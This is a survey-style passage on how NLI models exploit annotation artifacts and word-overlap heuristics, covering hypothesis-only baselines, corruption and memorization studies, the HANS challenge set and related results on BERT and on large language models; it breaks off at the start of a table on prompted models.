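Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the test in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The researcher keeps one part of the input, deletes the rest from the training and test examples, trains a model from scratch on what remains, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test set. When the remaining part is the hypothesis, the result is called a hypothesis-only baseline.

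Two teams trained hypothesis-only classifiers on MNLI and on its predecessor, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs with image captions as premises. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighboring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a bidirectional LSTM.

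| Dataset | Always guessing the most common label | Word-based classifier (Gururangan and colleagues) | LSTM (Poliak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The word-based classifier did almost as well as the LSTM, so most of the usable clues are probably in single words and short phrases. The clues also work in genres absent from the training data, since accuracy hardly fell on the mismatched set.

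### Give-away words and where they came from

Poliak and colleagues looked for give-away words by calculating how often each label $l$ goes with a word $w$:

$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

In SNLI, 88 percent of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, as were all 52 containing "Nobody". But each such word appears in only a small share of contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues found that none of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2 percent of them. A classifier therefore has to combine many clues. One is length, since neutral hypotheses tend to be longer than entailed ones.

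Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts and trace them to the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses:

| Label | Typical words | Likely writing strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors | Replace "dog", "guitar" or "beach" with something more general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, because | Add a plausible detail that the premise doesn't mention |
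| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping | Deny the premise, or describe something incompatible with it |

For SNLI, workers received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. Williams and colleagues used much the same procedure for MNLI. When the premise is a photo caption, "sleeping" is an easy way to write a contradiction because it conflicts with almost any activity. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged such habits. According to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced the dataset, they gave the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" with the sample hypotheses "There are animals outdoors" and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". "Animals" and "outdoors" became clues to entailment, and purpose clauses became clues to neutral.

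Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the only two for which people had been asked to write the hypotheses. Some gains did not come from artifacts. In one dataset, the model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which a person could also do without a premise.

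Hypothesis-only classifiers do better when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B write hypotheses from SNLI's instructions. A BERT model given only these hypotheses predicted the correct label 86 to 96 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

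### A flaw in the data or a fault in the model?

A hypothesis-only baseline has a limitation similar to that of a probe. It shows that labels can be partly predicted from hypotheses alone, but not that the model under study uses the clues in them. The baseline is a separate model trained without the premises, so it could only learn from those clues.

Gururangan and colleagues tried to connect the two by splitting each test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. They then tested three models trained on complete pairs. The best model scored 93.4 percent on easy SNLI items and 72.7 percent on hard ones, and 87.6 and 64.1 percent on matched MNLI. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is evidence of some reliance, but a model that copied the classifier's answers would have scored zero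 on the hard items, so these models were evidently also getting a good deal of information from the premise.

Changing the premise while keeping the hypothesis tests more directly whether a model uses the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took 300 SNLI items that a simple baseline had solved and edited the premises by hand so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", for example, they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, was right on 76 to 90 percent of the edited items for five of the six possible label changes, but on only 42 percent when a neutral pair became an entailment. Its average over all six was 73 percent, compared with 91 percent on the ordinary test set. RoBERTa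 usually followed the premise, although the artifacts may still have caused some of its errors.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this kind of test. They took pairs that a model had labeled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset. The correct label is then almost always neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. Models fine-tuned on MNLI did so in only 47 to 82 percent of cases, compared with 97 to 100 percent for models fine-tuned on RTE, an older and smaller NLI dataset.

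Neither the strength of the clues in a dataset nor ordinary accuracy reliably predicted these results. On one reading-comprehension dataset, models that saw only part of the input did very well, yet models trained on the full input nearly always changed their answers after a swap. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs to one model's MNLI training data, its rate of changed answers rose from 71.5 to 99.7 percent while its accuracy stayed at 89.3 percent. Even a near-perfect rate does not rule out every shortcut. A model that predicts entailment whenever the two sentences share many words would also pass, since random premises share few words with the hypothesis.

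A failed hypothesis-only baseline is equally easy to overinterpret, because some clues appear only when a model sees both sentences. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21 to 29 percent, below the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, and takes them as evidence against simple artifacts. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1 to 74.6 percent, so it solved 15 percent of the items it had previously failed. One of these items paired "camera" with "The young boy is crying". A person would learn nothing useful from "camera", but children in the training captions often smile at cameras, which makes crying less likely.

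### Removing nouns, verbs and word order

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) kept both the premise and the hypothesis but removed every word of a given class, such as nouns. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and removed the words from the training data, the test data or both.

| Nouns removed from | BERT accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|
| Neither | 83.7% |
| Training data only | 80.7% |
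| Test data only | 69.8% |
| Both | 73.4% |

One pair that BERT still labeled correctly was "To be sure, not all are." followed by "Every single is a." The sentences make little sense, but "not all" and "every single" still suggest a contradiction. The small drop in performance from corrupted training data is weaker evidence of shortcuts, because the test sentences were intact and BERT could still draw on its pretraining.

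The same corruption lowered accuracy much more on ANLI, a dataset designed to avoid easy clues. Over three rounds, its workers tried to write hypotheses that progressively stronger models would mislabel. In the first round's test set, removing nouns lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8 to 43.7 percent, and shuffling all the words lowered it to 35.5 percent, close to chance. Talman and colleagues took this as evidence that ANLI is the better dataset. ANLI still contains clues, though. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), the paper that introduced it, reports that a model trained only on ANLI hypotheses scored 51.0 percent in the first round. In the later two rounds, adding the premise raised accuracy by less than two points.

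The effect of missing words also depends on the task. In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022), Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues extended the experiments to eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. Removing nouns from the test data lowered RoBERTa's score for judging grammatical acceptability from 64.1 to 17.8 (a correlation times 100). On film-review sentiment, accuracy fell only from 94.6 to 87.3 percent. A review can remain clearly negative without its nouns, as in "an unclassifiably awful in - and". The model could also sometimes guess the missing words. In a set of paraphrases, it recovered a masked noun 14.7 percent of the time with all the other nouns in the sentence removed.

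### Why accuracy can survive corruption

Another explanation applies to large language models, whose pretraining text comes largely from the web and may contain the test items. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several sources of this contamination, including copies of benchmark files, blog posts that discuss the items, and instruction data in the same format. Searching for exact word sequences misses paraphrased copies. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately added benchmark items to pretraining data, and concludes that models memorize and use them.

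If a model still gets corrupted items right, it may be using a shortcut, remembering the items, or using real knowledge and whatever information remains. The third possibility need not involve anything shallow. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined 12 reasoning models that saw the answer choices but not the question, and found strategies such as recalling facts and eliminating options. These explanations lead to different predictions:

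| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Shortcut | Items solvable from the hypothesis lose less accuracy, unless the corruption removes the clue words. New items with the same clues behave the same way. |
| Memorization | Items in the pretraining data lose less accuracy. The advantage disappears on new items. |
| Real knowledge or remaining information | Accuracy survives even when the dataset has no clues of the hypothesis-only kind. |

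### Eight language models under the same corruptions

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested these predictions in November 2026 on eight large language models without fine-tuning them. Four have public weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3. The researchers ran the other four, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, through a hosting service. They used 19 corruptions, including removing or keeping certain word classes, shuffling words and deleting the premise, but applied only some of them to the hosted models.

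Corrupted input often made a model give nearly everything the same label. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer gave one answer to 96 percent of MNLI items. A model might still rank the items sensibly while favoring that label, so raw accuracy can exaggerate the loss of information. Let $s_{ik}$ be the score that a model gives to answer $k$ on item $i$. The researchers subtracted each answer's average score over all items before choosing the highest:

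$$\hat y_i=\arg\max_k\left(s_{ik}-\bar s_k\right)$$

This correction uses no correct labels. It can make a large difference. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22 percent of its above-chance MNLI performance by raw accuracy but 49 percent after correction. The share kept is

$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{corrupted}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

where $c$ is chance accuracy, here 33.3 percent. OLMo 3 32B, for example, fell from 90.8 to 73.3 percent on MNLI, so it kept 40.0 of 57.5 points, or 70 percent.

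| System | Kept on MNLI without nouns | Kept on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |

Fine-tuned and prompted models show the same contrast, and the two OLMo sizes differ little, which suggests that the datasets are the main cause. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, is the exception. However, its results are weak evidence about reasoning models because it was tested on 400 items per task and its scores, like Mistral's, were not corrected for label bias.

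### Testing for memorization

Two tests did not support memorization of MNLI, the older dataset, as an explanation for its contrast with ANLI. A search of OLMo's public pretraining data for exact 13-word sequences found matches for 72 percent of the premises in ANLI's first round and 21 percent of MNLI's. Most of the ANLI matches probably come from Wikipedia, the source of ANLI's passages. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared. In the second test, Qwen3.8-27B guessed missing words about equally well in both datasets.

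Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared items whose premises appeared in the pretraining data with the rest, across four models, four test sets and five corruptions. Only 7 of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. Seeing the premise during pretraining did not seem to help. Too few hypotheses appeared in the data for a similar comparison, and the search could not detect paraphrased copies.

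The evidence for shortcuts on MNLI is clear in some models but not all. A hypothesis-only classifier was used to separate easy items from hard ones. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 fewer points on easy items than on hard ones when nouns were removed, and 18.1 fewer when the premise was removed. It lost more on easy items when only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words like "not" and "no". Qwen and the smaller OLMo model followed the same pattern. By contrast, GPT-4o lost 9.2 more points on easy items than on hard ones without nouns, and the other hosted models showed little or no effect.

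### Items that no model had seen

To rule out memorization more directly, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items. They took most of the premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses in two styles. One style followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided known clues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labeled the pairs, and the researchers kept those whose labels matched the intended ones. This left 168 MNLI-style items, 148 items written to avoid known clues, and 52 pairs from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

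| Model | No nouns: MNLI-style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI-style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
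| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | not tested | not tested |

The percentages are again shares of above-chance performance. With nouns removed, every model kept more of that performance on MNLI-style items than on cue-free ones. With function words removed, every model tested kept less. Memorization cannot explain this, because the items were new. The reversal also makes it unlikely that MNLI-style items are simply easier. The models scored 93 to 98 percent on intact cue-free items, so they could draw the inferences without these clues, but they used a shortcut when the corruption left one available.

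The new items probably exaggerate the size of the effect in MNLI. Language models wrote them, and the MNLI hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5 percent on the MNLI-style items, compared with 54.3 percent on MNLI itself. The two styles also differ in length, most items had only one human label, and all eight models were tested on the same small set, so their results are not independent. The experiment shows that shortcuts are enough to produce the pattern, but it does not rule out that the hosted models, whose training data are unknown, have also memorized parts of MNLI.

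Models also seem able to perform above chance on corrupted inputs without relying on shortcuts or memorization. In one study, researchers corrupted the evidence passages for 1,519 yes-or-no biomedical questions from the BioASQ benchmark. A classifier given only the questions did no better on recent test sets than always giving the more common answer. Yet with no evidence, five language models kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance ability to separate "yes" from "no" questions. The models showed no sign of having memorized the benchmark, and the most likely explanation is that they had already learned the biomedical facts.

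## HANS: a test for three heuristics in natural language inference

A hypothesis-only baseline detects clues in the hypothesis alone, but an NLI model can also rely on shortcuts when it compares the hypothesis with the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set that tests for these shortcuts. Every word of each hypothesis in HANS also appears in its premise, but only half of the pairs are entailments. McCoy et al. found that BERT, which scored 84 percent on MNLI, labeled 88 percent of the non-entailed pairs as entailment.

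### Three heuristics that MNLI rewards

The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model may label this pair correctly because it represents who paid whom, or because it follows a much simpler rule and answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. Swapping the two nouns in the premise distinguishes the two methods, because the simpler rule still gives "entailment", which is now wrong.

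McCoy and colleagues targeted three rules like this. The last two columns show how many MNLI training pairs support each rule and how many contradict it.

| Heuristic | Assumption | Example where it fails | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
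| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken string of its words. | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete unit of its syntax tree, such as a clause. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence has full word overlap, so each row's count includes the cases in the rows below it.

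When an MNLI hypothesis uses only words from its premise, the correct label is entailment 89 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time in the dataset as a whole. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted these pairs again and found nearly the same proportion: 2,139 entailments, 69 neutral pairs and 172 contradictions.

Even the 261 exceptions may do little to keep a model from learning the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning another shortcut, that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction, and still use the overlap rule for everything else.

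The overlap rule also costs almost nothing in accuracy. Let $p$ again be the share of items on which a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. For lexical overlap in MNLI's training set,

$$p=\frac{261}{392{,}702}\approx 0.07\%$$

A model that applied the overlap rule wherever it fits and handled all other pairs perfectly would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, so an ordinary test set would almost certainly not reveal that it uses the rule. A looser rule that also counted high but incomplete overlap would have more exceptions. Because MNLI covers several genres, McCoy and colleagues suspect that exceptions are rare because of how crowd workers write hypotheses, and that they are also rare in similar datasets.

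### Thirty templates

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates for entailed pairs and five for non-entailed pairs. They generated 1,000 pairs from each, which makes 30 templates and 30,000 items. One of the subsequence templates is

$$\text{The } N_1\ P\ \text{the } N_2\ V.\ \not\rightarrow\ \text{The } N_2\ V.$$

where $N$ stands for a noun, $P$ for a preposition and $V$ for a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". To keep the heuristics apart, the lexical overlap items never use a subsequence of the premise as the hypothesis, and the subsequence items never use a constituent.

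HANS has two controls that rule out simpler explanations for a model's answers. If it paired "The student read the book" with "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis just because books don't read, so McCoy and colleagues chose nouns that are plausible subjects and objects of the verbs. They also controlled for how often each verb appears in the relevant constructions. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model might fail this item if its training data contained "believe" only with a noun as its object. HANS therefore uses only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction the item needs.

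HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear. For example, "The judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor did not help the judge, but he may have. McCoy and colleagues took each model's most probable MNLI label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the probabilities of those two labels instead, or merging the labels before training, made little difference.

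### Results for four models

They trained four models on MNLI. Three of them represent sentences in ways that might favor a different heuristic each. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences and has no information about word order. ESIM processes the words in sequence with an LSTM. SPINN combines words into phrases by following a syntax tree that it receives as input. The fourth was the smaller BERT model.

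| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Averaged over all of HANS, BERT scores about 55 percent and the other models 50 or 51. These averages are near 50 percent because the models were almost always right when the heuristics gave the correct answer and almost always wrong when they did not. A model that guessed would instead score about 50 percent in every HANS column.

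DA ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge" and had to fail on many of the items. ESIM has access to word order but did no better. SPINN did best on the subsequence items, where the hypothesis is a string that cuts across phrases in the parse tree SPINN uses. McCoy and colleagues took this as a sign that the tree had helped, though the differences are only a few points and come from one training run per model.

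### BERT's results by construction

BERT's successes were concentrated in a few constructions. The last column gives its accuracy on the entailed template with the closest matching construction.

| Construction | Non-entailed example | BERT, non-entailed | BERT, entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | no counterpart |
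| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 25% | 100% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% | 77% |
| Clause after "if" or "unless" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. / The senators ran. | 50% | 100% |
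| Main clause beside such a clause | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. / The doctors resigned. | 0% | 100% |
| Clause after a verb | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. / The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% | 99% |

BERT's 39 percent accuracy on the non-entailed conjunctions came partly from answering "non-entailment" more often on conjunctions in general. It answered "entailment" on 77 percent of the entailed conjunctions and 61 percent of the non-entailed ones, a difference of only 16 points.

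The clauses after "if" and "unless" are better evidence that BERT distinguished the two cases. It always accepted "The banker ran" after "Because the banker ran", but only half the time accepted such clauses after words like "unless". A single word is enough to tell these cases apart, whereas a model has to use the order of the nouns to reject a subject-object swap, and BERT never did so.

### A model that always answers "entailment"

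A model that ignored its input and always answered "entailment" would score 100 percent on half of HANS and 0 on the other half, which is almost exactly how DA and ESIM scored. HANS cannot distinguish this model from one that uses the overlap heuristic, because it has no low-overlap items, where the two models' answers would differ.

MNLI does have such items. A model that always answered "entailment" would get only about a third of MNLI right, so a model with 84 percent accuracy must give the other two labels to many pairs. Something about the HANS pairs must therefore lead it to answer "entailment". Word overlap is the obvious candidate, but HANS sentences are also short, repetitive and sometimes odd ("The lawyer by the actor ran"). A model might conceivably answer "entailment" by default on sentences like these.

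BERT's results on individual constructions count against such a default, since changing "because" to "unless" often changed its answer. They also count against the strictest version of the heuristics, under which BERT would have got every non-entailed item wrong. BERT was less accurate on subsequence items (4 percent) than on constituent items (16 percent), even though the constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule. It may have learned a broad rule with exceptions for certain words, or the subsequence items may just be harder. McCoy and colleagues described the models' behavior only as consistent with the heuristics.

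More direct evidence comes from changing the overlap while keeping the correct label. McCoy and colleagues mention an earlier test in which Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which lowers the overlap. The results also pointed to an overlap heuristic. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4o reword MNLI pairs to remove a suspected clue and used a second language model to check that the relationship between the sentences stayed the same. They then measured how much the rewording changed the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI.

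In both models, rewording a sentence to remove each of three word-overlap clues reliably lowered the probability of "entailment". In a check of 100 rewordings, 94 kept the correct label. Rewording also changes other things about a sentence, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, together with the MNLI scores, this result makes an overlap heuristic a much better explanation than a general preference for "entailment".

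### How people did

McCoy and colleagues also tested people on HANS items to check whether the items were simply too hard. The 95 crowd workers averaged 76 percent, and three linguists averaged 97 percent. The crowd average excludes another 105 workers who missed at least one of ten easy control questions. Crowd workers had scored 92 percent on MNLI in earlier research, so HANS is harder for them.

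Some of this difficulty was expected, because several HANS templates use sentences like one that misled people in an earlier reading experiment. Some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" later answered that Jerry had played the violin.

The crowd workers' errors, however, had a different pattern from the models'. The workers were right on 75 percent of the entailed items and 77 percent of the non-entailed ones, so they had no general tendency to accept a hypothesis because its words appeared in the premise. The linguists' score shows that careful readers can find the intended answers, though each linguist labeled only 114 HANS items.

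### Retraining with HANS-like examples

To test whether the models could learn to avoid the heuristics, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates to MNLI's training data, an increase of about 8 percent. BERT and ESIM then scored 99 or 100 percent on every part of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90. DA still got only 26 percent of the non-entailed overlap items right, as expected for a model that doesn't represent word order. BERT's MNLI accuracy barely changed (84.4 percent, up from 84.1), while DA's and SPINN's fell by 6.4 and 3.1 points. So BERT had enough capacity to get these items right, but MNLI's original training data contained too little evidence against the heuristics.

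Near-perfect scores after training on the same templates could also come from memorizing them. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment five times, each time withholding six of the 30 templates from training and testing on those six. BERT's results varied widely:

| Withheld construction | Correct label | BERT, MNLI only | BERT, retrained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
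| Relative clause on the subject | Non-entailment | 1% | 93% |
| Adverbs such as "probably" | Non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| Passive | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| Passive | Entailment | 100% | 0% |
| Clause after "because" | Entailment | 100% | 3% |

BERT transferred what it had learned to some new constructions, including subject-object swaps, but not to passives. When training included only entailed passives, BERT labeled all the non-entailed ones as entailment, and when training included only non-entailed passives, it labeled the entailed ones as non-entailment. It seems to have learned another shortcut, linking passive premises to whichever label they had in training.

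Retraining also helped somewhat on sentences unlike those in HANS. One outside test swaps the two things being compared, such as two animals in a sentence about which is nastier. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones.

Zhang and Pavlick ran an experiment in the opposite direction on Llama-2-7B, a much larger model that they had fine-tuned on MNLI. They trained it further on machine-written pairs, selected so that every entailed pair had full word overlap and no other pair did. Its accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items in HANS fell toward zero. Their unselected machine-written data, in which overlap predicted entailment only slightly better than in MNLI, did not consistently lower HANS scores. Both experiments suggest that the training data largely determine how strongly a model follows the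 heuristic.

### Why a behavioral test

At the time, many researchers were probing sentence vectors for grammatical information. McCoy and colleagues chose a behavioral test instead because it does not depend on how a model works internally. Probes need vectors, but HANS could test a system of hand-written rules as easily as a neural network.

This was useful even within their own study, because DA, ESIM, SPINN and BERT build very different internal states, which would have made it difficult to compare probe scores fairly. But the argument is about which models a method can test, not whether probes give misleading results. HANS scores also do not show whether BERT lacked the necessary syntax or had it and did not use it.

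### One hundred BERT runs

The BERT results above come from a single model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on MNLI 100 times. All the runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

On MNLI, the runs were almost interchangeable. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1 percent of items on average. On HANS, they differed enormously:

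| Non-entailed items | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – Subject-object swap | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| – Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| – Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence, all | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent, all | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The earlier score of 0 percent on subject-object swaps was therefore at the bottom of the range, and another run could easily have scored 20 or 40 percent. The failure on passives is much more reliable, since no run got more than 4 percent of them right. The general conclusion also holds, because every run was far below chance on the subsequence and constituent items. But small differences between single runs, such as SPINN's advantage over ESIM, could easily be due to luck.

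All 100 runs got the same 526 of MNLI's 9,815 development items wrong. Some of these items have debatable labels, but others have high word overlap without entailment. In one premise, a character leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names. This suggests that relying on word overlap also causes a few errors on ordinary MNLI items.

McCoy, Min and Linzen think that many different weight settings fit MNLI about equally well, so each run ends up with one of them by chance. As remedies, they suggest training data that cover more constructions, or models with stronger built-in preferences for certain kinds of rules. They also recommend testing several runs before drawing conclusions about an architecture.

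### Differences inside the same runs

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for these different settings in the weights of the same 100 models. They took the weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ of two models and mixed them in varying proportions:

$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

For each mixture, they measured the loss on MNLI, the error that training tries to reduce. If the loss stays low all the way from one model to the other, the two models lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

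The five models with the best accuracy on non-entailed overlap items were well connected to each other, and so were the five with the worst, but the loss rose between the two groups. Juneja and colleagues then used only MNLI data to sort the models into two clusters by the barriers between them. A model's position relative to these clusters predicted its accuracy on the overlap items much better than did the sharpness of its loss minimum, which some researchers associate with poor generalization.

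The models in the better cluster still had not learned correct inference. Models that avoided the lexical overlap heuristic tended to rely on the constituent heuristic, and vice versa. Models in one basin thus seem to favor a shortcut that needs some syntax, and models in the other a shortcut that ignores word order. The clusters also differed somewhat in MNLI accuracy, so HANS behavior may not be the only thing that separates them.

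Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, examined which layers differ between the ten best and ten worst runs on the overlap items. They joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. Models joined in the early layers did almost as well on MNLI as the originals. When the join was more than three quarters of the way up, combining a model from the best group with one from the worst lowered accuracy significantly, but combining two from the same group did not. A statistical comparison of the models' internal states on MNLI sentences also separated the groups only in the later layers.

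Brown and colleagues concluded that the runs build similar features at first and diverge in their final layers. They note that even their better group scored no higher than about 50 percent on the overlap items. Both studies could detect the difference between runs without processing any HANS sentences, which may help researchers find unstable behavior early. But they used HANS scores to choose the groups or interpret the clusters. MNLI data alone would have shown that the models differed, but not that some of them confused "The doctor visited the lawyer" with "The lawyer visited the doctor".

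### Fine-tuned models in 2025 and 2026

The HANS scores of fine-tuned models need to be kept separate from those of models that are only prompted, because fine-tuning on MNLI's labels rewards the heuristics. The table gives results without debiasing. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, repeated the BERT experiment with ten runs, and Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa three times each. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two larger models on a small part of MNLI.

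| Fine-tuned model | HANS, all | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | MNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 100 runs (2019) | 57% | 98% | 15% | 84% |
| BERT-base, 10 runs (2025) | 52% | not given | not given | 84% |
| BERT-base, 3 runs (2026) | 52.4% | not given | not given | not given |
| RoBERTa-base, 3 runs (2026) | 74.5% | not given | not given | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2026) | 69.6% | 99.9% | 39.2% | 92.0% |
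| Qwen 2.5 7B (2026) | 72.2% | 99.2% | 45.1% | 92.8% |

BERT still fails in the same way, labeling 94.7 percent of HANS items "entailment" in the 2025 runs. RoBERTa does far better, so its extra pretraining seems to weaken the heuristic even with the same fine-tuning data.

The Llama model has over 70 times as many parameters as BERT and scores 8 points higher on MNLI, but it still labels 61 percent of the non-entailed HANS items as entailment. Its overall HANS score reaches 69.6 percent only because it gets nearly all the entailed items right. The comparison with BERT is inexact because Gao and colleagues used less of MNLI and trained only a small set of added weights.

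### Prompted models

A prompted model may score near 50 percent on HANS for reasons other than relying on the heuristics, such as failing to follow the instructions. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B (2022)* describes a model with 530 billion parameters that scored 51.6 percent with no examples in the prompt and 73.2 percent with several. GPT-2 stayed close to 50 percent regardless of the number of examples.

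Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models before any instruction training. The models did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with even one, and the larger ones generally did best. The examples came from the benchmarks' own data, so they may have shown the models which kinds of pairs to expect, much as retraining on HANS-like pairs did for BERT. Memorization of test items is unlikely to explain the results, because Madaan and colleagues found almost no HANS items in the pretraining data of two models they trained themselves.

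| Prompted model | Examples in the prompt | HANS, all |
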